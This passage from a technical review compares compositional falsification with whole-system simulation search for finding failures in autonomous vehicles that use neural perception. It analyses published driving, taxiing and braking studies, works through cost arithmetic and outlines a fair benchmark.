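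Starting states vary continuously, so Pomalapally and colleagues estimate o and ι by kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every observed state and adds the curves up. The estimate becomes unreliable when the state has many variables. The method also requires a controller without memory. When the vehicle takes one of several roads at random ("choose"), the method averages the roads' probabilities. For several roads driven in a random order ("shuffle"), the method averages over the orders.

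### Twenty-eight comparisons in MetaDrive

Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving controller supplied with the MetaDrive simulator. They built seven scenarios from straights, curves, junctions and roundabouts, and paired each with four specifications, for 28 pairs in total. Two of the specifications limit how often or how long the car may drive slowly. The other two require the car to do something eventually, such as holding a large steering angle for three steps.

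The researchers first produced reference values from 1,000 full runs of each scenario for the baseline and 1,000 runs of each road type for the compositional method. The two sets differ by 0.039 on average. Sampling error would explain perhaps half of that difference, so combining the results for the road types probably also introduces error.

They then gave each method 15 minutes. The compositional method produced 14.6 times as many traces on average, though each covered only one piece of road. Its estimates differed from its references by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.039 for the baseline. Each method had its own references, so these figures measure how quickly an estimate settles, even if it settles on a wrong value. The last column below, calculated from the paper's published estimates, compares the compositional method with the full-run references instead.

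| Test | Baseline, own references | Compositional, own references | Compositional, full-run references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes on the clock | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.039 |
| Same total computing | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.046 |

The compositional method's lead in the 15-minute test disappears when accuracy is measured against the full-run references. The average also combines two groups of scenarios with opposite results. The baseline's error was about half the compositional method's on the five scenarios with a fixed order of roads (0.019 against 0.038), but more than twice as large on the two with a random choice or order (0.089 against 0.040), where the baseline completed only 20 to 49 runs.

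The second row of the table is the fairer test of whether splitting saves work. In the 15-minute test, the four road types ran in parallel for 15 minutes each, using an hour of computing in total. Full runs are independent, so the baseline could have used four processes too. When Pomalapally and colleagues cut the compositional method to 225 seconds per road type, or 15 minutes in total, the two methods were practically tied, even on their own references.

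The remaining saving comes from reuse. The baseline needs a new set of runs for every scenario, taking 75 minutes for the five with a fixed order, while one 15-minute set of road traces can serve all five. Pomalapally and colleagues say that a single set can serve every scenario, but their timed results do not show this for the two random ones. The tables list at most 312 traces for those two, compared with up to 14,871 for the others. The pass rates are also inconsistent. On one specification, a straight followed by a junction passed 67.5% of the time, while a straight followed by a random choice of curve, junction or roundabout passed 98% of the time. If a third of the random-choice runs had gone through the same kind of junction, their pass rate could not have exceeded about 89%.

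A further test allowed 60 minutes for the two random scenarios. On average, the baseline's estimates were still 0.063 from their references, and the compositional method's were 0.029 from theirs. But the baseline's largest errors are too big to be chance. One estimate from 76 runs was off by 0.188, more than three standard errors, so the timed runs and the reference runs probably covered different mixtures of scenes. The longer test is therefore weak evidence for either method.

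The references differed most, by 0.116, on the steering requirement in the scenario that shuffles a curve, a junction and a roundabout. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute this to the joins. In a full run, a car enters the roundabout in whatever state it left the curve, whereas the stored roundabout runs have their own starting states. Weights can correct for starting states that are too rare in the stored runs, but not for common arrival states that are missing from them. Varying the initial speeds and headings makes such gaps less likely.

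The same problem limits the method's use for falsification. A stored junction run that breaks the rules may begin in a state that no car would reach from the preceding road, so a tester would have to confirm it with a full simulation. Typical errors of 0.03 to 0.05 are also far too large for rare failures. They matter little when a requirement fails in 40% of runs, but they are 30 to 50 times as large as a failure rate of one in a thousand.

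### Splitting the specification over time

*Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems), by Chang, Xu and colleagues (2024), divides the requirements but simulates the whole system. It extends the rulebooks that Viswanadha and colleagues used to rank requirements by letting the ranking change during a run. For example, when a car approaches a stalled vehicle in its lane, staying in the lane ranks first until the car gets close. Avoiding the stalled vehicle then takes priority, and that rule no longer applies after the car has passed.

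Each stage of the drive has its own sampler. Every test simulates the complete drive, then the program splits the trace into stages and gives the chosen sampler only the rule violations from its own stage. A broken rule scores 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, so breaking a more important rule scores higher. The baseline uses the same sampling method with one fixed ranking for the whole drive. For each stage, the table gives the share of 900 tests in which the car broke at least one rule in that stage.

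| Scenario | Stage | Separate rankings | One fixed ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstruction | Approaching | 31.3% | 5.7% |
| Obstruction | Close to it | 100% | 100% |
| Obstruction | After passing | 57.1% | 35.7% |
| Lane change | Before | 73.9% | 57.8% |
| Lane change | After | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| Junction | Before | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| Junction | Crossing | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Junction | After | 62.0% | 62.0% |

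The split helped most where the fixed ranking found few violations. This is a gain for falsification, but part of it comes from the set-up, because each specialised sampler targets the stage where its results count while the single sampler has to cover the whole drive. Runs are no shorter than before, so the gain is in failures per test. Violations were also very common, and some were unavoidable because the car cannot obey both rules close to the obstruction. This explains the two figures of 100%.

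A variant that uses one sampler for all stages can handle rules that depend on how the run unfolds, such as the order in which cars arrive at a junction. In the lane-change scenario, it found fewer violations than the separate samplers, 64.1% and 36.6% in the two stages.

### Replacing perception with error probabilities

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the analysis by both component and scenario. They run the perception network on a set of labelled images and count how often it gives each answer in each true state. These counts replace the camera and the network. Combined with simple models of the controller and the vehicle, they give a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving between states in one step. Each condition, such as bright or dark light, has its own table.

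For a fixed number of steps in one condition, they reduce the chain to a summary with two parts. The vector b contains the probability of an error from each starting state, and the matrix A contains the probabilities of finishing safely in each state. Two summaries in a row combine into

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

An example in the paper has two safe states. In each period, a vehicle in the first state has a 0.2 chance of an error, a 0.6 chance of staying in that state and a 0.2 chance of moving to the second, where the chance of an error is 0.1. A vehicle that starts in the first state therefore has a total chance of an error over two periods of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

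The main case study is an aircraft that taxis using TaxiNet, a network from Boeing. The model has only 15 safe states, which combine five bands of distance from the centreline with three of heading. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. For an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9, the worst-case chance of leaving the safe states was 3.0% over two bright periods of 20 steps and 55.1% over two dark ones. A single table built from all the images gave 30.7%, which is too high for the bright periods and too low for the dark ones.

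In the second study, a small simulated racing car had a 33.8% chance of failing on four left turns in a row, 6.9% on four right turns and none on four straights. Watson and colleagues advise caution about the absolute figures because the models are so coarse.

The whole-system baseline here is PRISM, a standard tool for analysing Markov chains, applied to the same simplified model without splitting it. PRISM took 7.0 seconds for two bright periods and 481.7 seconds for 64. The summaries took 79.6 seconds to compute, and combining them took almost no time. If PRISM's time grows linearly with the number of periods, splitting is faster for sequences of more than about a dozen. The comparison included no simulations with the real network in the loop, so it does not show whether splitting would reduce the number needed.

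Watson and colleagues also derive a limit on the chance of an error when conditions change unpredictably. If the chance of an error in any one period is at most ε, and every period leaves the vehicle in a state where this still holds, the chance over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. They could prove that these assumptions hold with ε = 0.306 for an arbitrary mixture of light and dark. The limit is then 52% after two periods and 97% after ten, so it is useful only for short sequences.

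The approach also assumes that errors depend only on the current state and condition. The detector that always misses low trailers violates this assumption, because its errors come in unbroken runs and the table would represent them as independent.

### Sampling from a model of perception errors

Craig Innes and Subramanian Ramamoorthy combine parts of both approaches in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models* (2023). A perception error model is a statistical model that predicts how likely a detector is to make a mistake in a given situation, based on the detector's results on real sensor data. The simulator draws errors from this model, so it needs no images. As in compositional falsification, the tester analyses perception separately. But the search then runs the errors, controller and vehicle together in a complete loop, so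 it doesn't need a region of uncertainty or the assumption that constant failure is the worst case.

Innes and Ramamoorthy simulate dangerous errors more often than the model predicts and correct for this with importance weights. They tested the method on an automatic braking system with a camera-based obstacle detector and accurately estimated the probabilities of rare failures from a practical number of simulations.

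If the braking car's detector independently misses 5% of frames, random simulation would practically never produce the 18 misses in a row that cause a crash. If the simulator instead drops 90% of the frames, 15% of runs begin with 18 misses. Each of these runs gets a weight of (0.05/0.9)¹⁸, and the weighted average gives the correct probability under the error model. If that model wrongly treats misses as independent, the estimate is far too low. A crash found this way is a sequence of detector errors, and the tester still has to find real scenes that cause them.

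### Combining proofs with tests

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that splits a system into components and attaches a contract to each. A contract guarantees some behavior under an assumption, for example that the laser's distance reading is accurate if the air is free of rain and snow. The tester can prove a contract, test it in simulation, or assume it with a stated probability. The tool then combines the results into a lower bound on the probability that the whole system is safe. If the perception contract holds with probability at least 96% and the braking contract with probability at least 99%, both hold with probability at least 0.96 + 0.99 − 1 = 95%.

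The first case study is an emergency braking system that takes the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate when the car ahead is wide enough and that the laser is accurate in clear air. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the camera reading is. Vin and colleagues proved this last step in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The argument covers 35% of scenes, which therefore need no simulation. The second study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind, where similar reasoning covers 53% of scenes.

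| System | Whole-system testing, 8 hours | With contracts, 8 hours | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency braking | at least 91.55% safe | at least 94.59% safe | 99.8% |
| Drone | at least 99.61% safe | at least 99.81% safe | 99.9% |

The drone's gain is almost exactly what skipping simulations would produce. If n runs all pass, the lower limit p at 99.9% confidence satisfies pⁿ = 0.001, so a limit of 99.61% corresponds to about 1,770 runs without a failure. When only 47% of scenes need simulation, the same number of runs covers about 3,760 scenes and raises the limit to about 99.8%. Whole-system testing would take about 17 hours to reach the same limit.

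For braking, Vin and colleagues report that 15 minutes with contracts gave a better limit than 8 hours of whole-system testing. Skipping 35% of scenes lets the same testing time cover only 1.5 times as many, which is too little to explain the difference, so the two analyses must have arrived at different failure rates. The simulated sensors may sometimes fail in conditions where the contracts assume they are accurate. If so, part of the gain comes from that assumption rather than from more efficient testing.

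Neither study runs a neural network. In the braking system, for instance, the camera's reading is simulated as the true distance plus a small random error. The results show that trusted guarantees for some components can reduce the testing a complete system needs, but they do not measure how hard it is to analyse a perception network. Writing the proofs can take longer than running the simulations they replace. The braking system's proofs took significant time to write by hand, although Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone's in a few minutes.

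## What each approach assumes and what it costs

None of these experiments ran compositional falsification and whole-system search on the same system, but simple arithmetic shows what the comparison depends on. Suppose a whole-system search needs N complete runs to find a failure, and each run costs c. Its total cost is

N × c.

A compositional search pays for three kinds of work. It makes A abstract runs, in which a perfect or always-wrong stand-in replaces the network, at a cost of a each. It queries the real network on Q images at q each, and it confirms K candidate failures with complete runs. Its total cost is

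A × a + Q × q + K × c.

### A worked example

To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose a complete run takes 60 seconds of computing and a whole-system search needs 1,000 runs. That search takes 60,000 seconds, or almost 17 hours. Suppose a compositional search makes 2,000 abstract runs at 0.1 seconds each (200 seconds), 5,000 image queries at 0.05 seconds each (250 seconds) and 50 confirmations at 60 seconds each (3,000 seconds). It takes 3,450 seconds in total, about one-seventeenth as long.

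Confirmations account for 87% of that total. The abstract runs and image queries together add the equivalent of seven and a half complete runs, so the saving disappears at about 992 confirmations. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on whether a candidate is more likely to fail than a scene the whole-system search would try. In the example, one candidate in 50 fails, compared with one scene in 1,000.

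Compositional search saves little time when failures are common. If one scene in ten leads to a failure, random whole-system search takes 600 seconds on average, and the compositional search exceeds that time at its third confirmation. Improving the whole-system search also reduces the compositional search's advantage. Guidance that halves N lowers the break-even point to about 492 confirmations, and re-simulating only the changed part of each run lowers the average time per run.

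The formula omits the engineers' time. Splitting saves 15.7 hours of computing per search in the example. If an hour of computing costs $1, an engineer's hour costs $100, and building the stand-ins and the image function takes 16 hours, the preparation costs $1,600, saves about $16 per search, and pays for itself after about 100 searches. If only one scene in a million failed, random whole-system search would cost about $16,700, and the preparation would pay for itself in a single search as long as K stayed low.

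The published results do not include enough information to fill in these numbers for the original method. Dreossi and colleagues give no run times. Three of the six candidates they list were real failures, which suggests a K of about two, but they do not say how many others they tried.

### Why candidates turn out to be safe

Many component errors do no harm. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how often errors in one module of a driving stack cause a failure. They took 100 simulated drives in which Pylot, an open-source stack, had driven normally, and added random errors to the output of one module at a time. For perception, they resized or shifted the boxes that the system draws around objects. For prediction and planning, they moved points on the paths. The table gives the share of drives that failed, averaged over three repetitions.

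| Module | Small errors | Medium errors | Large errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception (10%, 20%, 50%) | 3% | 4% | 19% |
| Prediction (0.1, 0.5, 1 m) | 1% | 17% | 45% |
| Planning (0.1, 0.2, 0.5 m) | 3% | 15% | 31% |

(The paper gives 6% for medium perception errors, but its three repetitions average 4%.) A tester would need about 33 confirmations per failure at a rate of 3%, and about five at 19%. Both are far below the break-even point in the example. A compositional search might do better, because it tries errors only where they could matter. However, the rates for large perception errors are rough, since they ranged from 9% to 29% between repetitions.

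Some failures also happen only after a long series of errors. Suppose the braking car's detector misses one picture in five at random. The misses add only six or seven metres to the stopping distance on average, and the car has 35 metres to spare, so it practically never crashes. But a test on single pictures would soon find a miss and propose the scene as a candidate.

The tester can filter out such candidates by testing several pictures from the same approach. The car holds its speed until the first detection, so its distance from the obstacle in the first 18 pictures is known in advance, falling from 60 m to 26 m in steps of 2 m. If the detector misses the obstacle in all 18, the car will crash. This check takes 0.9 seconds at the example's rate, compared with 60 seconds for a complete run. It does not cover crashes in which the detector flickers, because the car brakes after one detection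 and the later pictures then depend on the network's outputs.

This feedback can produce both missed failures and false candidates. Suppose a network steers a car from camera images, and a tester samples pictures taken up to half a metre from the centre of the lane. At 20 m/s, an uncorrected heading error of one degree moves the car a metre sideways in three seconds. The tester never sampled the view from there, and the network may make a much larger error on it. A tester who instead samples pictures taken 3 m from the centre may find many errors in places the car never reaches.

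Drives on a public street also show that component errors and system failures can be only loosely related. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 kinds of disturbance, such as blur and fog, to recorded camera images and lidar scans. They then applied the disturbances that ran fast enough for live use to the sensors of a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h. Randomly thinning the lidar points reduced detections by 26% on the recorded data, but the car completed its route even at the highest severity. The car failed at all three severities of impulse noise, which had reduced detections on the recorded data by less than 4%.

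The camera network gave similar results. On the recorded data, simulated raindrops changed its steering commands more than simulated glass blur did (the mean squared errors were 0.80 and 0.23). In the driving tests, the car completed the route with the strongest raindrops, but at three of the five blur levels it steered too sharply and failed. Each setting was tested with only about one drive, so any single result could be luck, but the mismatch between errors on recorded data and failures while driving appears across many disturbances.

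Lambertenghi and colleagues think the timing of the lidar errors explains some of the failures. Parked vehicles briefly disappeared from the detector's output, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a clearer case in simulation. The Apollo driving stack detected a pedestrian, lost them for a few frames and planned a new path as if nobody were there. It detected the pedestrian again too late to stop.

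### Failures that a split analysis misses

A search for perception errors cannot find a failure in which perception worked correctly. Wang and colleagues ran two existing whole-system methods on Pylot for six hours each and checked which modules had made errors before each collision. Of 363 collisions, only 15 involved errors in perception alone. Another 237 could not be attributed to a single module, typically because several had made errors. Compositional falsification could still find some of these, since it confirms candidates on the complete system, but it would not target failures that begin in the planner. The exact counts depend on the error thresholds Wang and colleagues chose.

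Failures can also depend on how the parts combine. Corso and colleagues describe a method that splits a traffic scene by road user, estimates the probability of a crash with each of the other vehicles separately, and combines the estimates with a simple rule such as the mean or the maximum. Suppose a car can avoid a vehicle on its left by moving right, and a vehicle on its right by moving left. The probability of a crash with either one alone is zero, so the mean and the maximum are also zero, even though the car can't avoid both vehicles if they close in together.

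The method deals with this by learning a correction from runs of the complete scene:

P(s) ≈ F(P₁(s₁), …, P_M(s_M)) + δ(s).

Here s is the state of the whole scene, Pᵢ is the estimated crash probability with vehicle i alone, F is the combining rule and δ is the learned correction. In the example, δ would have to be close to 1. Corso and colleagues report that this approach increased the number of failures found in a complex driving simulation. However, the correction needs complete runs, which reduces the saving.

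Assuming that an always-wrong classifier is the worst case can also hide failures, as with the van at the junction. A simple way to avoid this is to skip the always-wrong version and search every start from which the car is safe with perfect perception, a larger region that includes the van example. Dreossi and colleagues suggest this method, but only as a shortcut.

Skipping the always-wrong version may increase the running time only modestly. If that version would have excluded 60% of these starts, and candidates are spread evenly among them, skipping it raises the number of confirmations in the worked example from 50 to 125 and halves the number of abstract runs. The total becomes 7,850 seconds, still less than a seventh of the time whole-system search takes. For a system with a strong backup, such as a radar that prevents most crashes, the always-wrong version excludes more starts, so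 skipping it adds more time.

### When splitting makes the search smaller

Splitting the system reduces the number of dimensions in each search when the two parts share few variables. Of the four variables in the emergency braking study, speed and gap determine whether the car can stop, while gap, sideways position and brightness determine the picture. Only the gap appears in both parts.

With ten values for each variable, a complete grid has 10,000 scenes. The split version needs 100 combinations of speed and gap, each run with both stand-ins, plus 1,000 pictures. In general, if s variables are shared, p affect only the physics and r affect only the pictures, a grid with m values per variable needs

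mˢ⁺ᵖ⁺ʳ complete runs, or 2mˢ⁺ᵖ abstract runs and mˢ⁺ʳ pictures.

At the costs in the worked example, the complete grid takes 600,000 seconds, and the split version takes 70 seconds before any confirmations.

If speed blurred the image and the car had to steer as well as brake, all four variables could affect both parts. The split version would then need 20,000 abstract runs and 10,000 pictures, which would take 2,500 seconds before confirmations. It would still be far faster than the whole-system search, but only because each test is quick, since the number of dimensions would be the same. In practice, a whole-system search would not simulate a full grid. The number of random samples needed to find a failure depends on the share of scenes that fail, not on how many variables describe them. Reducing the number of dimensions matters most for grids and surrogate models, which need enough samples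 to cover the space.

A system that uses a single network from camera to steering has no useful place to split, but network analysis can still be combined with search. Corso and colleagues cite a method that pairs white-box analysis of the network with a tree search over runs of an image-based controller. Unlike whole-system search, this method needs access to the network's weights.

### What each method requires

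The table compares the two main approaches with reachability analysis and splitting by scenario.

| | Whole-system search | Compositional falsification | Reachability on a grid | Splitting by scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the network | None beyond running the system | Run it alone on chosen images | Run it at every grid state | None beyond running the system |
| Model of the plant | A simulator | A simulator that also works with stand-ins for the network | Equations of motion | A simulator |
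| Image map | The simulator renders each scene | A function from scene properties to pictures | A renderer that works from any state | The simulator renders each scene |
| Simulator features | Run a scene to the end; some searches also save and restore states | Replace the network's output | Place the vehicle in any state | Start each piece from many states |
| Memory in the controller | Allowed | Hard to test with single pictures | Only as extra state variables | Not allowed |
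| Specifications | Anything a program can check on a finished run | STL in the original studies | Avoid unsafe states, or reach a goal safely | Those that a finite run can settle |
| Output | One failing run | Failing runs linked to network errors | An approximate set of failing starts | A probability |

Whole-system search accepts the widest range of specifications. Elimelech and colleagues point out that it can even use a purely qualitative requirement that has no robustness formula, such as a human preference about the route, although the search then has less guidance. In their experiment, the random trees needed fewer control loops than uniform sampling on the medium and hard tracks, even though they did not use a distance to failure. The trees that did use one needed fewer still.

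Simulator access can be a problem for whole-system search too. Some reinforcement-learning falsifiers read the simulator's state after every step, which Corso and colleagues note is often difficult in large, detailed simulators. They describe an alternative that chooses each disturbance using only the starting state and earlier disturbances. For compositional falsification, Dreossi and colleagues wrote their specifications in STL and chose their tool, Breach, to match, but they say that other languages and tools would also work.

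### The case for each approach

The main advantage of whole-system search is that a team can use it on almost any system that runs in a simulator, and can keep using it after replacing the perception network or the planner. Every failure it reports is a complete failing run, whichever component caused it. Corso and colleagues call black-box validation "often the only feasible option for large complex systems".

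A search that can run on a large system may still miss rare failures. Guidance can help a great deal, but it tends to lead the search to whatever fails most easily. Only a small share of the failures in the Pylot experiment were pure perception failures, which suggests that a team looking for weaknesses in its perception network could wait a long time to find them.

Compositional falsification is most useful when the network passes a simple answer to the rest of the system and backups make most of its errors harmless. In the worked example, 1,200 queries to the network take as much computing as one complete run. Testers can also reuse some of the work. The region of uncertainty remains valid after the network is retrained because it does not depend on the real network, and a map of the network's errors remains valid after engineers adjust the brakes. In the example, reuse would save at most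 13% of the computing, because confirmations take so much more than the other steps, but it would also save engineers' time.

A whole-system search can borrow much of the compositional approach: it can skip scenes outside the region of uncertainty, and it can use the network's errors as guidance without analysing the network separately. The MoDitector tool does the latter. It scores each complete run by the target module's error, minus the average error of the other modules, minus the smallest distance between the car and any other object. It then uses high-scoring scenes as starting points for new ones.

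MoDitector found about 55 collisions caused by perception alone across four traffic scenarios, while the best of three other whole-system methods found about 18. The comparison favours MoDitector because the other methods did not target failures of a single module. The result still suggests that access to a component's errors is valuable even without splitting the system. However, the tester needs each module's output and the true positions of objects from the simulator.

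### A fair test

A fair comparison would run both approaches on the same systems, with the same specification, simulator, scene variables and total budget for each system. An emergency braking system with a camera and a radar would be a good starting point because it is easy to split into components, but it should not be the only system tested. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared four falsification algorithms on a set of control systems with neural networks, and every algorithm failed on at least one system that another could falsify. The comparison should therefore also vary how rare failures are and how much the radar can compensate for the camera. It should include a network that steers directly from images, and the results should include any failure of the compositional method to handle that system.

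Four searches would separate the possible sources of a saving:

- random sampling of complete runs
- a tuned, guided whole-system search
- the same guided search, restricted to the region of uncertainty
- full compositional falsification

If the restricted search did as well as the full compositional method, the saving would come from discarding irrelevant scenes. If it did much worse, testing the network on single pictures would matter more.

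The budget has to include all work done before the first complete run. Kundu and colleagues, for example, leave out the time needed to train one of their surrogate networks because it can serve many specifications. That is reasonable for a team with many specifications but misleading for a team with one, so a fair test would report both the time for the first search, including training, and the average over several searches. Money may be a better common unit than seconds. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues limited their language-model search to 100 simulations because of the model's fees, which would be missed by counting only simulations. The budget should also include the hours engineers spend on stand-ins, image functions and tuning. Elimelech and colleagues rank methods by the expert knowledge they need, but only informally.

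Time to the first failure varies so much that the usual ten trials per method are too few. If its standard deviation is about equal to its mean, as under random sampling, ten trials can reliably separate two methods only if their mean times differ by a factor of about 2.4. With fifty trials, that factor falls to about 1.5. Fifty random searches of 60,000 seconds each would take 35 days on one machine, so running them on a small cluster is practical. The time spent on trials that find no failure should be counted in full.

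The test should also report how many different kinds of failure each method finds, using grouping rules fixed in advance. Replaying each failure with perfect perception would show whether better perception could have prevented it. Compositional falsification is designed to find failures that better perception could have prevented, while whole-system search also finds failures that it could not have prevented, so a single total would treat the two as equivalent.

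A literature search found no study that ran such a test. In the closest comparison, by Pomalapally and colleagues, the two methods performed almost equally when given the same total computing. However, that study split drives by road type and estimated probabilities instead of searching for failures.
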